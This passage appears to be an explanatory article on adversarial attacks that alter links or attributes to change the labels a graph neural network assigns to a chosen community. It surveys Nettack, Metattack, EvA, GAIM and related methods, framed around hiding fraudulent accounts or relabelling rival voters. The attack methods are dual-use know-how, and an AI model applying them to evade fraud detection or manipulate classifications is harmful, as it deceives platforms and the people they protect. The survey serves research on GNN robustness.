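# Attacks that shift the labels of a whole community in graph-based classifiers

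## How a classifier labels nodes by their neighbours, and how it can be attacked

A graph-based classifier labels people, accounts or documents partly by their connections. A social network might use one to find fraudulent accounts, and a political campaign might use one to guess how people will vote from their online connections. These classifiers work well because connections carry a lot of information, but an attacker who controls a few connections can change the labels of other people's accounts. Research on attacks against graph neural networks began in 2018. Most of it has dealt with attackers who want to change one label or spoil as many labels as they can. Changing the labels of a particular group, for example to hide a ring of fraudulent accounts or relabel a rival party's voters, is a different problem.

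Companies have used these classifiers for years. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, listed malware, fake reviews and auction fraud among their targets, and noted commercial deployments against malware and fraudulent users. Those deployments used collective classification, an older family of methods that spreads scores from labelled nodes along the links. The newer family is the graph neural network (GNN), which computes each node's representation by repeatedly combining it with those of its neighbours. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls GNNs the default class of model for relational data, and *BOCLOAK* (2026), a study of attacks on bot detectors, says social media bot detection increasingly relies on them. Bahi also warns that the designs at the top of public leaderboards are seldom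 deployed. The early attack experiments used small public datasets and simple networks, so their results are better evidence of how the attacks work than of how they would affect a working fraud detector.

### Graphs, labels and political blogs

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. For a graph with $N$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ records the links in $N$ rows and $N$ columns. The entry $a_{uv}$ is 1 if a link joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise. Nodes usually also have attributes, such as the words in a document or the fields of a user's profile. A second matrix $X$ stores these attributes, with one row per node.

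Node classification starts from $A$, $X$ and a few known labels, and predicts the remaining labels. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled documents per class. For Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven classes, that is 140 labels, or about 5% of the papers. The words and citations of all the other papers were available during training, but their labels were not. This is called the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, the nodes that need labels are not available until after training.

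Links help a classifier because linked nodes tend to share labels, a tendency known as homophily. The standard example is *The Political Blogosphere and the 2004 U.S. Election* (Adamic and Glance, 2005), which listed 1,494 American political blogs, 759 liberal and 735 conservative, and recorded which of them linked to which in February 2005. Of the links that started in either camp, 91% ended in the same camp. Because the camps were nearly equal in size, that figure would have been about half if links had been unrelated to politics. Most of the links came from blogrolls, the lists of favourite sites in bloggers' sidebars. The political labels came from blog directories and the researchers' own reading, and the researchers accepted that a dozen or so might be wrong.

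The blog network has since become a routine test for attacks. Researchers usually ignore the direction of the links and keep only the largest connected piece, which has 1,222 blogs and 16,714 links. Most blogs' politics can be inferred from the links alone. The method in *Overlapping community detection in networks via sparse spectral decomposition* (2020) sorted these blogs into two communities this way and misplaced only 52.

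### The graph convolutional network

Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is the GNN that most of the early attacks took as their victim. Each of its layers applies one formula:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's representation after $l$ layers, and $H^{(0)} = X$, the node attributes. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the layer's weights, which all nodes share and which training adjusts. $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself, so that each node's new representation also draws on its own previous one. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of the number of links each node has, including the self-link. $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

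Multiplying by $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. Neighbour $u$ enters the sum for node $v$ with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}$, where $\tilde{d}$ is a node's number of links. A single neighbour therefore has little influence on a node if either of them has hundreds of links.

The usual model stacks two such layers:

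$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\text{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

The softmax turns each row into probabilities, one per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

In a classifier with $k$ layers, a change to one node can affect nodes up to $k$ links away. For example, consider two layers and a chain of three nodes in which the only links are from $b$ to $t$ and from $b$ to $c$. The first layer mixes $c$'s attributes into $b$, and the second mixes $b$ into $t$. Without the ReLU, the weight of $c$'s attributes at $t$ is the entry of $\hat{A}^2$ for $t$ and $c$. Counting self-links, $t$ and $c$ have two links each and $b$ has three, so each step has a weight of $1/\sqrt{6}$ and the two steps together have a weight of $1/6$, or about 0.167. The weight of $t$'s own attributes is $5/12$, so anyone who can edit $c$'s attributes can move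 $t$'s score by a fair amount. An attacker can also change $t$'s score by editing $c$'s links. If $c$ gains a link to a fourth node, its link count rises to three and the weight of its attributes at $t$ drops to 0.136, even though the links and attributes of $t$ and $b$ are unchanged.

The gain in accuracy from all this mixing is large. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer network without links labelled 56% of nodes correctly, and a two-layer GCN labelled 80%. That gap is roughly what an attacker on the links has to play with, at least at first sight. (It can get worse than that, as the attack on the whole graph below shows.)

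### What an attacker may change, and what an attacker knows

A perturbation is one change to the graph, such as an added link, a removed link or an altered attribute. Attackers can't make unlimited changes, so studies impose a budget. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, count every altered attribute and every altered link as 1 and require the total to be at most $\Delta$. Wang and Gong give links different weights. A link between two accounts that the attacker already owns uses little of the budget, while a link to an honest user's account uses more, since the attacker has to compromise that account first. Other work looks for the smallest budget that succeeds, as *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) does for each node separately.

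The budget an attacker needs to change a node's predicted label depends on the node's margin, which is how far its score is from the point where the label changes. Zügner and colleagues compute the margin as the probability of the node's correct class minus the highest probability among the other classes. A liberal blog that the classifier rates 80% liberal and 20% conservative has a margin of 0.6. The classifier mislabels a node when its margin is below zero.

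Timing matters as well. In an evasion attack the attacker changes the graph after somebody has trained the classifier, whose weights stay as they were. In a poisoning attack the changes come before training and so affect the weights too. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, cover both cases with one formula, which in slightly simplified form is:

$$\max_{\hat{G}} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G}), y_i\right) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_j \mathcal{L}\left(f_{\theta}(G'), y_j\right)$$

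The attacker picks the altered graph $\hat{G}$ that maximises the classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of its error. The classifier's weights $\theta^*$ come from training on $G'$. The attack is called evasion if $G'$ is the original graph and poisoning if it is the altered one. Zügner and colleagues regard poisoning as the realistic case for transductive classifiers, since the owner trains on the same graph that needs labels. That seems right for transductive classifiers, but Sun and colleagues point out that inductive uses are common in practice, even though few studies cover them. For example, a platform that trains a detector once and then scores new accounts every day is open to evasion.

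Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. With full knowledge (the "white-box" case), the attacker has the classifier's weights and all the data behind it. Wang and Gong describe partial knowledge by whether the attacker knows each of three things: the classifier's parameters, its training labels and the complete graph. An insider may know all three, while an outsider with a web crawler may have only part of the graph. An attacker who can't inspect the classifier can train a surrogate model, work out the changes on that, and hope that they also work on the real classifier.

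### Changing one node's label

Zügner and colleagues introduced Nettack in 2018, and it became the reference method for attacks on a single node. Its surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, so the two weight matrices merge into one and the scores reduce to $\hat{A}^2 X W$. Nettack trains this surrogate on the clean graph. It then computes how far each permitted change to a link or attribute would shift the target's score towards a wrong class, makes the change with the largest shift, and repeats until it has used up its budget of changes. To keep the changes inconspicuous, it keeps the overall distribution of link counts statistically close to the original and gives a node only attributes that plausibly go with the ones it already has.

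Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target, the node whose label the attacker wants to change, from the nodes the attacker can alter. In a direct attack, these are the same node. In an influencer attack, the attacker alters only other nodes, which in the experiments were five randomly chosen neighbours of the target. They attacked 40 correctly classified nodes in each of five random splits of the data, and retrained the classifier on the altered graph each time. On the political blogs, the share of targets that a GCN still labelled correctly fell from 93% to 6% under direct attack, but only to 86% under attack through neighbours. On Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers, it fell from 90% to 1% under direct attack and to 67% through neighbours.

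The attacker had a generous budget of the target's number of links plus two. An average blog in this network has about 27 links, so the attacker could add more links than the blog had to begin with. Even a crude baseline that linked the target to random nodes from other classes brought the blogs down to 36%. In a two-party network, random links to the other party do much of the damage. Density is a likely reason that attacking through neighbours achieved so little on the blogs, since five neighbours are most of a typical Cora-ML paper's links but less than a fifth of a typical blog's. The blog data also have no attributes for the attacker to alter.

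Nettack's direct attacks still did serious damage with access to only 10% of the Cora graph, while its attacks through neighbours needed about 75%.

The fast gradient attack (FGA), introduced the same year in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018), is simpler. It trains a GCN, defines a loss $L_t$ for the target node alone, and computes the gradient $\partial L_t / \partial A_{ij}$ for every pair of nodes. A positive gradient means that adding a link between $i$ and $j$ would raise the target's loss, and a negative one means that removing a link would. FGA changes the pair with the largest absolute gradient, skipping pairs where the link to be added already exists or the link to be removed doesn't. It then recomputes the gradients and repeats. The attacker can restrict changes to the target's own links, to links elsewhere, or not at all.

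Zügner and colleagues objected to using gradients because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a link can only be added or removed whole. When they plotted gradients against the true effect of flipping a link, the two sometimes differed even in sign. Nettack avoids this problem by computing the exact effect on its surrogate. However, Chen and colleagues reported that the gradient-based FGA had higher success rates than Nettack and altered fewer links, so gradients can still guide an effective attack, at least when the attacker recomputes them after every change.

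### Lowering accuracy over the whole graph

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced a poisoning attack usually known as Metattack. It tries to make the trained classifier mislabel as many nodes as possible, regardless of which wrong labels they receive.

This is harder to compute, because every candidate change to the graph leads to a different trained classifier. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training procedure. It trains a surrogate for 100 steps, then differentiates back through all of them to estimate how each possible link change would affect the error after training. It makes the most damaging change, retrains the surrogate from scratch, and repeats until the budget runs out. Since the attacker doesn't know the true labels of the unlabelled nodes, the strongest version uses the surrogate's predictions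 instead.

Changing 5% of the links raised a GCN's error rate from 6.4% to 22.5% on the political blogs, from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML, and from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer, another citation network. On Citeseer, the GCN then did worse than a simple model that ignores links.

Most of the changes followed the pattern expected from homophily. On Cora-ML, 71.4% of them added links between nodes of different classes. But this pattern doesn't fully explain the damage, because a baseline that used all the true labels to randomly add links between classes and remove links within them raised the error on the blogs to only 11.2%. Zügner and Günnemann left open why Metattack's particular choices are so destructive.

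Metattack works by spoiling the training, so it would accomplish very little as an evasion attack. In a test that changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML, weights trained on the clean graph still gave 83% accuracy on the poisoned graph, against 85% on the clean one. Weights trained on the poisoned graph gave 52% even on the clean graph.

Stronger attacks have since appeared. *EvA* (2025) uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients to choose a set of link changes, and lowers accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. Researchers still use Nettack and Metattack as benchmarks, for instance in *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025).

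### Relabelling a chosen group

Neither attacking the whole graph nor attacking a single node suits an attacker who wants to change the labels of a particular group. An attack on the whole graph makes changes wherever errors are easiest to cause, and those errors may not help the attacker. For example, if a fifth of all blogs are assigned to the wrong party, but equally many are switched each way, neither party gains. Attacking the group's members one at a time is possible, but probably wasteful. Zügner and Günnemann tried something similar as a comparison, running Nettack on a new random target for each change. On Citeseer, this raised the GCN's error rate to 31.9%, compared with 34.6% for Metattack, which optimises its changes for all the nodes together.

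In an attack on a group, the attacker has a target set, the nodes whose predicted labels the attacker wants to change, and an attacking set, the nodes whose links and attributes the attacker can alter. The goal is to change the targets' labels to the desired label with the least effort or within a fixed limit on effort. Wang and Gong's attacker selects particular fraudulent accounts and needs the classifier to label all of them as normal. In *Electioneering the Network* (Sharma and Singh, 2024), the attacker must convert a fixed number of voters on the rival side, no matter which ones.

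Whether the members of a group are close to one another in the graph makes a great difference. Some experiments choose groups without considering this. *Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* (2018), for example, compared attacks on a single node with attacks on 100 nodes from the test data. Other experiments deliberately use groups of nearby nodes. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021), each group had three targets at most two links apart, and the attacker had to mislead the classifier about all three by adding one new node. The attack succeeded on 92.6% of target nodes in a Reddit network and on 63.5% in Citeseer, where attributes are yes-or-no entries, which gives the attacker fewer options.

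A community is a larger version of the close group, a set of nodes with more links among themselves than to the rest of the graph, and often with a label in common. Targeting a community makes better use of the attacker's limited budget of changes, because in a two-layer network a new link to one blog also slightly shifts the scores of that blog's neighbours. If the targets are one entire political camp, about nine in ten of those neighbours are targets too, whereas if the targets are a hundred blogs picked at random from the whole graph, most of the neighbours are not.

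## How aiming at a group changes which links are altered

An attacker with one target looks for the change that moves that target's score the most. With a hundred targets, a single new link can move many scores by different amounts, so the attacker needs a method for adding up these movements. Which link the attacker chooses depends on the method, even in a graph of four nodes.

### Five ways to state the goal

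Let $T$ be the target set and $G'$ the altered graph. Let $m_i(G')$ be the margin of target $i$, meaning its score for its current label minus its score for the label the attacker wants. The margin is positive until the target converts and negative afterwards. An attacker could then try to:

- minimise the sum of margins, $\sum_{i \in T} m_i(G')$
- minimise the sum of margins capped at the decision point, $\sum_{i \in T} \max(m_i(G'), 0)$
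- maximise the number of conversions, $\sum_{i \in T} \mathbf{1}[m_i(G') < 0]$, where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise
- convert everyone, so that $m_i(G') < 0$ for every $i \in T$
- find the smallest budget that gives at least $C$ conversions, $\min_{G'} \text{cost}(G')$ subject to $\sum_{i \in T} \mathbf{1}[m_i(G') < 0] \geq C$

The last of these has no fixed budget. With the others, the attacker has to stay within $\Delta$ perturbations.

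The sum of margins is the easiest objective to work with, because almost every change to the graph alters it a little, which gives a gradient-based attack a usable gradient. But lowering one target's margin from −0.2 to −0.3 counts as much as lowering another's from 0.05 to −0.05, although only the second change flips a label. If the targets whose labels have already flipped are also the easiest to move, the attack will keep lowering their margins further.

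Capping the sum removes that waste, but the capped sum still rewards lowering a target's margin from 0.9 to 0.8, even if the budget could never bring it below zero. Counting conversions avoids both kinds of waste, but it gives very little guidance, since most single changes push no target's margin below zero and so leave the count unchanged.

Wang and Gong's fraudster has particular accounts to protect, so an attack that changes the label of every target suits them. The account whose label is hardest to change then determines how many links must be altered. Sharma and Singh's campaign needs only $C$ voters, so it can target those who require the fewest link changes and ignore the rest.

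Papers often state one of these goals and optimise another. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* defines success as the number of mislabelled targets, but its attack, G-NIA, is trained to minimise the plain sum of margins. These margins are differences between probabilities, so no target can contribute less than −1, which limits how much the attack can gain by pushing already mislabelled targets further.

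### A hub and three leaves

In a small example, a hub $a$ has links to three leaves, $b$, $c$ and $d$. All four are targets with a starting value of 0.15. The attacker owns accounts with a value of −1. Each account can link to one target and has no other links. A node's score is its value after two rounds of averaging. In each round, every node takes the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values. A target is converted if its score is negative, so the score is also the margin. This model is a two-layer GCN without weights or attributes that uses plain averages instead of weighted sums.

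Suppose that two attackers link to $a$. In the first round, $a$ averages four values of 0.15 and two of −1, which gives −0.233. Each attacker averages −1 and 0.15, which gives −0.425, and the leaves stay at 0.15. In the second round, each leaf averages 0.15 and −0.233 and ends at −0.042, while $a$ ends at −0.106. All four targets have changed label, although only $a$ received new links.

| New links go to | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Sum of margins | Capped sum | Converted |
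|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0.054 | −0.169 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.354 | 1 |
| $a$ | −0.011 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.094 | 0.105 | 1 |
| $b$ twice | 0.006 | −0.281 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.025 | 0.306 | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | −0.088 | −0.246 | 0.035 | 0.035 | −0.264 | 0.070 | 2 |
| $b$ and $c$ | −0.042 | −0.169 | −0.169 | 0.150 | −0.231 | 0.150 | 3 |
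| $a$ twice | −0.106 | −0.042 | −0.042 | −0.042 | −0.231 | 0 | 4 |

An attacker who can add two links and minimises the sum of margins links to $a$ and $b$, which converts only two targets. Much of that sum comes from pushing $b$ far past the decision point. The sum is the same for the placement that converts three targets and the one that converts all four. Minimising the capped sum selects the placement that converts all four, though the capped sum also ranks $a$ and $b$ (two conversions) above $b$ and $c$ (three). With links to $b$ and $c$, the last leaf $d$ stays at exactly 0.15 because the nearest attacker, three links away, is too far to affect it.

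Now suppose the attacker plans for each target separately. The smallest change that converts $b$ alone is one link to $b$, and the same goes for the other three targets, so the plan uses four links. An attacker who worked through the leaves and checked the scores after each link would notice that $a$ converts along with $b$ and $c$, and stop at three. The joint attack needs two. An attacker targeting a single leaf has no reason to try the hub first, because one link there only lowers the leaf's score to 0.035.

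The least-budget curve is uneven for the same reason. One link produces one conversion, and two links produce four. For an attack that adds one link at a time and counts conversions, $a$ and $b$ are tied at the first step. If it starts with $b$, it can't produce more than three conversions.

Attacking through the hub works here because the targets start close to the decision point. If the leaves start above 0.2, two links to $a$ no longer change their labels, while a direct link to a leaf still changes its label at any starting value below about 0.38. Indirect effects reach more targets but are weaker for each, so they work well on a group of nodes that share neighbours and start near the decision point, and much less well on a group that starts far from it.

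### Spending on nodes near the decision point

Many real attacks on thousands of nodes maximise cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so an attack can keep altering links to increase the cross-entropy of a node that the classifier already mislabels.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, set out two conditions for a better loss. It should level off once a node is confidently mislabelled, and it should react most strongly to nodes near the decision point. One of their proposals is the hyperbolic tangent of the margin with its sign reversed:

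$$\tanh\left(\max_{c \neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\right)$$

Here $z_c$ is the node's raw score for class $c$, before the softmax, and $c^*$ is the correct class. The slope of this curve is 1 at the decision point and about 0.07 two units away on either side. Unlike the capped sum, it therefore discounts both nodes that are already misclassified and nodes that are unlikely to flip. Their other proposal, masked cross-entropy, leaves out nodes that the classifier already mislabels. It made a greedy gradient-based attack more than 200% stronger but hardly helped one that used projected gradient descent, so a better loss isn't enough by itself.

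*Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) calculates how strongly each loss pulls on a node to which the classifier gives the correct label with probability $q$. For cross-entropy, the pull is $2(1-q)$, so a node that is already misclassified at $q = 0.02$ gets a pull of 1.96, while an undecided node at $q = 0.5$ gets 1. An earlier attack, GraD, uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm, which makes the pull $2q(1-q)$. The misclassified node then gets about 0.04 and the undecided node gets 0.5.

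Peng and Xu also criticised the way poisoning attacks such as Metattack use a surrogate's predictions in place of the true labels. These attacks keep only the top class, so they treat a blog that the surrogate rates 51% liberal the same as one rated 99%. If the 51% blog is really conservative and the network has only two parties, pushing it away from "liberal" pushes it towards its correct label, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Their other criticism is that the attack computes these labels once, on the clean graph, and never updates them as the graph changes.

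The MetaDist attack compares the full class probabilities of two models, a "teacher" first trained on the clean graph and a "student". At each step, the attack trains the student from scratch on the altered graph. It then updates the teacher once, using the final gradient from the student's training, so that the teacher's labels reflect the altered graph. Finally, it changes the link that should most increase the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, $\sum_c q_c \log(q_c / p_c)$, where $q_c$ is the student's probability for class $c$ and $p_c$ is the teacher's.

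Peng and Xu altered 5% of the links and retrained a GCN. On the political blogs network, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 68.1%, compared with 74.4% for GraD and 77.6% for Metattack. When they replaced the reverse divergence with the ordinary one, which gives the most weight to nodes already misclassified, accuracy fell only to 75.0%. When they froze the teacher, it fell to 72.4%. On this network, how the loss distributed the link changes mattered more than updating the teacher's labels.

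Their attack did not target a chosen group. For an attacker who does target one, the true labels matter less, because converting a node means changing its predicted label, which the surrogate model estimates directly. Stale information is still a problem, because the list of targets left to convert changes after every altered link.

One of their results suggests that pushing a converted node further is not always a waste. The nodes that GraD converted mostly ended with 40–70% confidence in the wrong label, while MetaDist's ended close to 100%. A node that the surrogate only just misclassifies may well be classified correctly by the real classifier. In the hub example, the leaves end at −0.042, a small safety margin. An attacker who can't inspect the classifier therefore has reason to set the cap somewhat below zero.

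### Leaving the hard nodes alone

Another way to avoid waste is to decide in advance which nodes to attack. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, first attacked every node separately and found that most needed only a few false links. They then tested which properties of a node best predicted whether an attack on it would succeed. In most cases, a small margin and a small number of links were the best predictors, ahead of several measures of how central or clustered the node is.

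The partial graph attack first drops nodes that the classifier probably mislabels already, then nodes with many links, then nodes with large margins. For each remaining node, it considers removing nearby links and adding links to nodes from the class that the classifier ranks second for that node. It ranks these changes by gradient on a surrogate model and makes the highest-ranked ones until the budget runs out.

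With 5% of the links altered after training, a GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 82.0% to 66.3%, compared with 68.9% under the strongest competing attack, a greedy method by Geisler and colleagues. On Cora-ML, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 62.6%, compared with 67.2% under the greedy attack. A baseline that randomly removed links within classes and added links between classes barely changed accuracy on either dataset.

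For a campaign that needs any $C$ voters, picking easy nodes is plainly sensible. For a fraudster with a fixed list it solves nothing, since the difficult accounts stay on the list. (How the attacker came by the list matters too, as the experiments on hiding fraudulent accounts show.)

Two of the filters could also hurt a group attack. Zhu and colleagues can't see the true labels, so they treat a very small margin as a sign that the classifier is already wrong, and they filter out those nodes. This makes sense when the goal is to lower accuracy, but when the goal is to change predicted labels, it removes the nodes that are easiest to convert. The filter on link counts is risky because every link the attack adds must have a selected node at one end. In the hub example, a threshold that kept only the leaves would rule out both links to $a$, and therefore the only two-link attack that converts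 the whole group.

### Changes that only work together

In the hub example, the first link to $a$ converts one target and the second converts three more. An attack that scores links one at a time will tend to miss such pairs. *EvA* (2025) gives this as one of its main arguments for using evolutionary search instead of gradients. A gradient estimates the effect of each link by itself, but two changes that would each lower the attacker's loss can raise it when made together. The paper gives examples of this from Cora-ML, along with cases where the gradient misjudges the effect of a single link. It adds that gradients need a smooth substitute for the attacker's real goal, full access to the classifier or a surrogate, and memory that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

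EvA searches over whole attacks, each a list of as many link flips as the budget allows. It starts with random lists, applies each one to the graph, and measures the classifier's accuracy on the attacked nodes. It keeps the lists that lower accuracy most, makes new ones by joining the front of one to the back of another, and then replaces some entries at random. Two links that work well together can be kept as a pair, even if neither is much use alone.

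To save budget, each random replacement link must touch an attacked node that the current list hasn't yet flipped, because more links to a flipped node gain nothing for that node. The link's other end may be a flipped node, an idea also used in attacks that convert a rival community.

In one test, a GCN was trained on part of Cora-ML, and the attacker then altered a number of links equal to 10% of those at the attacked nodes. EvA lowered accuracy to 42.0%, PRBCD (a gradient attack by Geisler and colleagues that uses the tanh loss) to 58.5%, and the partial graph attack to only 64.6%. The partial graph attack was therefore weaker than PRBCD here, although it was stronger in Zhu and colleagues' own tests. The set-ups differ in several ways, including whether the classifier sees the whole graph during training, and it isn't clear which difference explains the reversal.

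An ablation of EvA on the same task separates the effect of the objective from that of the search. A basic evolutionary search that optimised cross-entropy left accuracy at 76.9%, and adding the replacement rule lowered it to 68.8%. Using the number of correct labels as the objective instead lowered accuracy to 48.3% without the replacement rule and 42.0% with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimising the count itself rather than cross-entropy, which is a poor substitute for it. EvA did nearly as well with the tanh loss as with the count, which suggests that its lead over PRBCD comes mostly from the search.

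Accuracy can guide the search only because there are many targets. With one target, accuracy is either 0 or 1, so it doesn't show how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. *EvA* therefore switches to the tanh loss for single nodes. In the single-node test, PRBCD did better when one link could be changed and EvA did better with two or more, as expected if the difficulty lies in finding combinations of links. With up to ten changes per node, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on 2.

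Planning an attack on all the nodes jointly is difficult, however, because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. On Ogbn-Arxiv, a much larger citation network, a joint search with a 10% budget left accuracy at 63.5%. Splitting the attacked nodes into batches and attacking them in turn, each batch with its own share of the budget, brought accuracy down to 47.6%. On the small Cora-ML graph, splitting didn't help. The best joint attack is at least as strong as the best batch-by-batch attack, since it could make the same changes, but the search may not find it.

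In the *EvA* test most like an attack on a group, the attacker controlled 1,000 random nodes in Ogbn-Arxiv and targeted 1,500 others, as someone might buy a thousand accounts to influence other users. With a 1% budget, EvA lowered accuracy on the targets to 59.3%, compared with 64.9% for PRBCD. With 5%, the two were nearly equal, at 53.9% and 54.7%. Random targets in such a large graph probably have few neighbours in common, so the test is weak evidence about targets from one community. EvA also has to run the classifier many times. A fraudster would have to do this on a surrogate, because submitting thousands of trial graphs to a platform's detector isn't practical.

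### One altered node, several targets

An attacker can also affect several targets with one change by altering the attributes of a node near them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GAIM*, looked for a few ordinary nodes whose altered attributes would flip the labels of as many neighbours as possible. They excluded the 10% of nodes with the most links, reasoning that celebrities' accounts are hard to tamper with.

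GAIM gives each remaining node an influence score, the number of nearby nodes it could flip by itself. To compute this it uses a surrogate without the ReLU, in which changing attribute $d$ of node $i$ by one unit moves neighbour $j$ from label $\hat{c}$ towards label $c$ by

$$\omega_d = \alpha_{ij}\,(w_{dc} - w_{d\hat{c}})$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight with which $i$'s attributes reach $j$, and $w_{dc}$ is the surrogate's weight for attribute $d$ and class $c$. The best plan pushes each attribute to the top or bottom of its permitted range, depending on the sign of $\omega_d$, and keeps only the changes with the largest effects. GAIM repeats this for every neighbour and builds the final change from the attributes that come up most often.

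Yang and colleagues noticed that the best changes for different neighbours looked very similar. This is because the neighbour enters the formula only through $\alpha_{ij}$, which scales all the attributes equally and so doesn't change their ranking. If the attacker wants to move every neighbour from the same label to the same other label, one change is best for all of them.

Attacking a community has an advantage over attacking a whole graph, because the attacker can push all the labels in the same direction. In a two-party network of blogs, a change that pushes nearby blogs towards "conservative" helps mislabel the liberal ones but makes the conservative ones harder to mislabel. That second effect is a drawback for an attacker who wants errors of any kind, but not for one who only wants to relabel the liberal blogs. Even in its undirected version, GAIM requires all the flips it credits to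 a node to go to the same wrong label. In an attack on a GNN called JKNetMaxpool on Citeseer, dropping this rule made the attack weaker, leaving accuracy at 55.9% instead of 51.3%.

Yang and colleagues also tested two label-targeted attacks. One counts only neighbours that currently have label $c_t$ and tries to change their label to any other. The other counts only neighbours that would end up with label $c_t$, whatever label they started with. With two labels, moving nodes out of one means moving them into the other, but with seven the two goals differ.

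The attacker altered 1% of the nodes in Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, and 2% of those nodes' attributes. In the larger Flickr and Reddit networks, the limits were 0.1% of nodes and 5% of their attributes. Driving nodes out of a label cut that label's accuracy by an average of 69.4% on Cora, 35.9% on Citeseer, 41.6% on Pubmed, 20.4% on Flickr and 92.6% on Reddit. Yang and colleagues plotted only the three worst-hit labels in each network, so these averages may well describe the most vulnerable groups. Reddit's attributes also have a very wide permitted range, which allows large changes. Driving nodes into a chosen label was somewhat less effective and often raised the error rate for other labels.

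GAIM's score counts the neighbours that each altered node can flip alone, and it counts no neighbour for more than one altered node. A link to the hub would therefore score one conversion, the same as a link to a leaf, and the scoring would miss the pair of links that converts all four targets.

In G-NIA's test with three targets, the attacker could add only one node to attack all three. The attack is a neural network that learns from many groups and then plans an attack on a new group without further optimisation. It averages the three targets' representations and uses that average, along with the labels involved, to generate the new node's attributes. It then uses those attributes to choose which of the targets and their neighbours to link the node to. The node could have at most three times the network's average number of links per node, or half the number of candidates if that was lower,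 which made the limit about 11 in the Reddit network.

The test used every suitable trio that didn't overlap with another: 2,959 in Reddit, 2,620 in a network of Amazon products and 578 in Citeseer. A fifth of them were held back for the final measurement. G-NIA made the classifier mislabel 95.4% of the targets in the Amazon network, compared with 87.3% for AFGSM, an older injection attack adapted to the same task. AFGSM almost matched G-NIA on Citeseer, with 63.2%, but reached only 51.9% on Reddit.

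These figures are percentages of individual targets misclassified, although the stated aim was to mislead the classifier about all three members of each trio. If 92.6% of the Reddit targets were misclassified, then all three members were misclassified in between 78% and 93% of the trios. For Citeseer, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 63.5%. Attacking a trio was also harder than attacking a single target. In Reddit, adding one new node with a single link misled the classifier about a single target 99.9% of the time.

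### A graph factor and a weight factor

The pattern in GAIM's formula, where the position of the neighbour and the direction of the change enter separately, holds more generally. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, proved a version of it for changes to attributes. Like Nettack, they worked with a GCN without the ReLU, so that the weights of its $L$ layers merge into one matrix $W$. A change $\Delta X$ to the attributes then shifts the scores by $\hat{A}^L\, \Delta X\, W$. If the squares of all the changes may add up to at most $\gamma$, a change that produces the largest shift, as measured by the matrix's spectral norm, is

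$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\; \frac{\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert \tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1} \rVert}\; w_1^{\top}$$

The fraction is the graph factor, a column with one entry per node, proportional to the square root of the node's link count. It determines how much to change each node. The weight factor $w_1$ determines what to change, and is the direction in attribute space to which the classifier's weights react most strongly. The graph factor doesn't depend on the weights, and the weight factor can be computed from the weights alone.

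The square root comes from the averaging. Any pattern of changes across the nodes is a mixture of the eigenvectors of $\hat{A}$, which a round of averaging only rescales. In a connected graph, each round shrinks every eigenvector except one, whose entries are proportional to the square roots of the nodes' link counts. The attacker therefore puts the whole budget into this pattern, because it doesn't fade. A node with 64 links gets a change four times as large as a node with 4.

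For a single target $t$, Mafi and colleagues derived a similar product. The graph factor becomes the column of $\hat{A}^L$ for $t$, which lists how strongly each node's attributes reach $t$, and the weight factor becomes the direction that best separates $t$'s correct label from the runner-up. Adding this up over a target set gives the corresponding rule for a group, provided that every target should move from the same label to the same other label. The weight factor stays as it is, and the change at node $i$ becomes proportional to

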